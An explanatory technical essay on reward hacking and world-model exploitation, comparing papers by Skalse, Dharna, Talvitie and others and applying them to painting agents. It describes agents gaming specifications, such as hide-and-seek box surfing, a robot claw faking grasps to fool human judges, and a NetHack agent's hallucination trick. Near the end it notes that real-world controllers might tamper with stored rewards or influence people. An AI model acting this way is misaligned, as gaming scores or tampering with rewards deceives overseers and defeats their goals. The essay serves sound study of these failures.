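Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and sort the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has glitches or omissions that let the controller avoid the intended challenge. They put learned world models in the second group, alongside bugs in physics engines. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

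Dharna and colleagues sort the cases partly by how researchers fixed each fault. In one StarCraft II experiment, the agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues count the case as a flawed environment. They note that the case would have gone in the reward group if the researchers had penalised the agents instead. In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever across an endless plain. The researchers added both outer walls and a penalty, and Dharna and colleagues say the case could easily have gone in either group.

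The thick digits would be just as hard to classify. They would count as a flaw in the environment if the fix were to retrain the stand-in on short, curved strokes, and as a flaw in the loss if the fix were to penalise such strokes. Classifying exploits by remedy helps a developer who has to choose one, but it gives little information about what caused the exploit.

### Pictures that the real program cannot draw

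The two kinds of fault can also be impossible to separate. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows this with a simple shooting game. The player loses 1 point for firing a bullet, and gains 10 for hitting a target or 20 for hitting its centre. A learned model predicts each pixel of the next frame from the surrounding patch of 7 by 5 pixels. For some pixels of a target, the patch does not include the bullet below, so the model draws the hit incorrectly, producing an image that never occurs in the real game.

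The rules of the game don't define a reward for that image, so a reward function could give it any value and still be correct for every real state. Talvitie suggests 20 points, because in the real game the same actions hit the centre. More generally, the reward for a state in the model should match the reward for the real state that the same actions lead to. In Talvitie's experiments, planning with a flawed model could work well with a reward function trained this way but fail catastrophically with a "perfect" one.

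The same reasoning applies to a line thicker than any brush in MyPaint. The distance formula assigns a loss to that line, but the researcher's goal concerns only pictures that MyPaint can draw. By Talvitie's reasoning, the stand-in's picture should receive the loss of whatever MyPaint draws from the same strokes. The ordinary distance is then the wrong loss for the stand-in's pictures, even though it is right for MyPaint's, so it is harder to argue that the researcher specified the goal correctly.

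### Reversed rankings

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues define exploitation by comparing how two models rank policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a painting agent, the simplest case is a choice between two drawings:

| Drawing | True loss | Stand-in loss | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
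| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The real renderer and the stand-in form an exploitable pair because A is better in the renderer and B is better in the stand-in. A controller that minimises the stand-in loss chooses B, which makes the real picture worse by 0.10. If B's stand-in loss were 0.19, B would still have a transfer gap of 0.11, but the controller would correctly choose A.

The definition adapts an earlier one for rewards, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but never reverses the owner's preferences. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above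 cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have the two rooms cleaned.

### Why reversals are almost unavoidable

Reversals are hard to avoid once a controller can choose at random between actions. Suppose drawing P has a loss of 0 and drawing Q has a loss of 1 in both the renderer and the stand-in, while drawing M has a loss of 0.40 in the renderer and 0.50 in the stand-in. The three drawings rank in the same order in both. But a controller that draws Q 45% of the time and P otherwise has an expected loss of 0.45 in both, so it does worse than M in the renderer and better than M in the stand-in.

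Skalse and colleagues use this argument for rewards, and it carries over to learned models if a controller can pick a whole policy at random and keep to it. It doesn't cover policies that choose afresh at every step, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses slopes instead. A policy's expected reward changes smoothly as its probabilities change. If a small change raises the expected reward in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Avoiding this requires the two slopes to point in the same direction everywhere, and the paper proves that the models then rank all policies identically.

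The result holds for any set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one of them. The exceptions are models that rank the policies in the same order as each other and models that give every policy the same value. Restricting the controller to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this result, because those sets also include every small variation on at least one policy.

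A finite list of policies has no such variations. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite list, an imperfect reward without reversals always exists, although the later paper adds a small condition missing from their theorem. Learned models have no such guarantee. The counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. This task has no safe imperfect model, but only because no model can get the ranking wrong, which also makes exploitation impossible.

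### From a model exploit to a reward hack

The paper also shows how to turn any model exploit into a reward hack. Suppose policy B scores higher than policy A in the learned model but lower in the real environment.

1. Run both policies in the real environment, and count how often each takes each action in each situation. Later steps count for less.
2. Define a new reward for each combination of action and situation as B's count minus A's count.
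3. Compare the policies under this reward, still in the real environment. B always scores higher, by the sum of the squared differences between the counts.

The true reward ranks drawing A above drawing B and the new reward ranks B above A, so the two rewards are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. In painting, a new reward of this kind would add points for strokes that appear only in B and subtract points for strokes that appear only in A. A controller choosing between the two drawings in MyPaint itself would then pick B.

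The converse is not true. Suppose a researcher wants red strokes, but the program mistakenly rewards blue ones. A controller that paints only in blue earns the full reward and achieves nothing the researcher wanted. No error in a model of the canvas could cause the same mistake, because the number of red strokes depends only on the controller's choices.

These results give limited support to treating model exploitation as a special case of specification gaming, because the new reward reproduces the model's mistake for one pair of policies and may differ from the model on all other pairs.

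### How far ahead a model is safe

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also examines how far ahead a controller can plan before large reversals become possible. The analysis builds on the simulation lemma, a standard result from Kearns and Singh (2002) that bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's total reward. The lemma uses a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

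Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let q be the largest error in the predicted reward, and p the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. The original lemma limits the error in the total reward to

q/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, q = 0 and p = 0.02, the limit is 198, which is useless because the total reward cannot exceed 100. The formula adds a fresh error at every step, until the model has misplaced more than all of the probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree, which is at least (1 − p)ᵗ after t steps. Their limit is

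1/(1 − γ) − (1 − q)/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

or about 66 in the same example. They construct a case where the error reaches this limit exactly, so no better formula exists under these assumptions. A controller trained in the model loses at most twice this error, by the same argument as the earlier 2δ bound.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this limit to calculate a safe horizon. Let k be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. A reversal counts as larger than k only if both models separate the two policies by more than k. For drawings A and B, the losses differ by 0.10 in the renderer and 0.08 in the stand-in, so the reversal exceeds any k below 0.08. If the reward is correct, no reversal larger than k can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

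H = ½[(1 + k) + √((1 − k)² + 4k/p)].

With p = 0.01 and k = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With p = 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so making the model 100 times as accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. A simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(k/p), gives 10 and 100 steps.

The formula gives almost no protection for a painting stand-in, because it treats two canvases as different states even if they differ by one faint pixel. A stand-in whose pictures always differ slightly from the renderer's therefore has p = 1, the worst possible value, and a safe horizon of only 1 + k. The 2δ bound is more useful because it depends on the error in the loss.

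### A reversal that training may never find

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which holds for SPIRAL's grid of discrete commands but not for strokes with continuous coordinates. The theorems about learned models also assume that the reward is correct, and under them any reversal counts, however small or obscure.

A reversal can exist without training finding it. In the example with drawings P, Q and M, a controller trained in the stand-in would choose P, the best drawing in both the stand-in and the renderer, rather than draw Q 45% of the time. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments with hand-made proxy rewards in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

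Whether training finds an exploit also depends on the strength of the search. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for NetHack, a dungeon game, that had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent instead stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic mold and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. This worked 40% of the time. Earlier methods had not found the trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent explored more effectively. A stand-in that seems safe with one controller may therefore be exploited by a stronger one.

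### When only the finished picture counts

None of these papers applies the theorems to renderers, so what follows is an inference. If the controller chooses all its strokes before MyPaint draws anything, and only the finished picture is scored, the list of strokes can count as a single action that ends the task. No later steps remain for an error to affect, so γ is 0 and Lobel and Parr's limit reduces to q, the error in the reward.

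The stand-in's mistakes must therefore appear in the reward. Training uses d(C(a), x) where it should use d(R(a), x), and the difference is an error in the loss. Choosing drawing B over drawing A is then a reward hack by Skalse and colleagues' definition, with no need to construct a new reward. If the researcher instead treats each stroke as an action and each canvas as a state, the same mistake counts as an error in the model of the environment. For painting agents of this kind, the classification depends only on how the researcher describes the problem.

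This shortcut does not work for Doom because the controller responds to every frame, so a wrong prediction changes its next action and the states it reaches. *RENEW* (2026), which tries to repair learned world models, accordingly defines model exploitation by errors in predicted transitions, not predicted rewards.

### Simulators written by hand

Controllers also exploit hand-written simulators. After the researchers enclosed the hide-and-seek arena, the seekers learned to stand on a box and surf it over the hiders' walls. This worked because the software let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall by hitting a corner at the right angle. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

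A bug in handwritten code is usually easier to repair than an error in a neural stand-in. A programmer can find the faulty rule and change it without touching the others, but a stand-in has no separate rule to fix, and retraining it on one kind of stroke may change how it draws the rest. A controller can also follow a neural stand-in's gradients to its errors, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to find the bugs by trial and error.

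In another respect, the stand-in is the easier case, because comparing its picture with MyPaint's shows whether it was wrong. The hide-and-seek simulator was the entire world of the task, so box surfing had no transfer gap. Box surfing counts as a fault only because the researchers wanted strategies like those of human players.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model predicts how good a result is, while a stand-in predicts what the result will be. Optimisation exploits errors in either. Researchers often limit this by penalising a controller for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each outcome by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, uses this formula to predict which outcomes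 training will amplify.

Suppose 1% of a robot's attempts are failures that the reward model scores 1 point higher than every other attempt. If β, the weight of the penalty for changing the attempts' probabilities, is 0.25, training raises the share of these failures to 36%. If β is 0.1, their share exceeds 99%. The same calculation applies to a stand-in that makes 1% of drawings look better than they are, provided the controller chooses drawings at random and training penalises any change in their probabilities.

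The true score is harder to obtain for a reward model, because it usually comes from people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues that avoided this problem by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the controller further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, the same pattern as a true loss that falls and then rises. But the gold model is itself a network, so the experiment shows how one learned score diverges from another, whereas a painting researcher can compare the stand-in with the actual rendering program.

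Human judges can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched video clips and judged whether a robot claw was grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. The experimenters fixed this by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Evaluators that discard information have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that if a language model's score depends only on its final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning looks the same as a sound deduction.

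### Checking against the real environment

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend training a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before anyone relies on it. In painting, the swap test provides this validation, and it is quick with a fast program. A bad stroke does no damage, so the researcher can wipe the canvas and try again as often as needed.

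Many real environments do not allow this. A robot can break things, and a dangerous traffic plan cannot be tested on real drivers. Real environments may also change in response to the controller. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the Lucas critique, the argument from economics that a policy based on a model of the economy can fail because people adapt to the policy. MyPaint draws strokes by the same rules whatever the controller has learned, so a swap test remains informative as long as the controller and the targets stay the same.

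Krakovna and colleagues also note that a controller acting in the real world, unlike one in a sealed simulation, might be able to change its own objective by altering the computer that stores its reward or influencing the people whose preferences it is meant to satisfy. A painting controller outputs only stroke settings and has no access to the program that calculates the loss.

Testing in reality also cannot correct a badly chosen score. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search, run entirely on real hardware, was meant to configure a circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The winning circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. It earned a nearly perfect score because those signals looked stable over the two milliseconds of each measurement.
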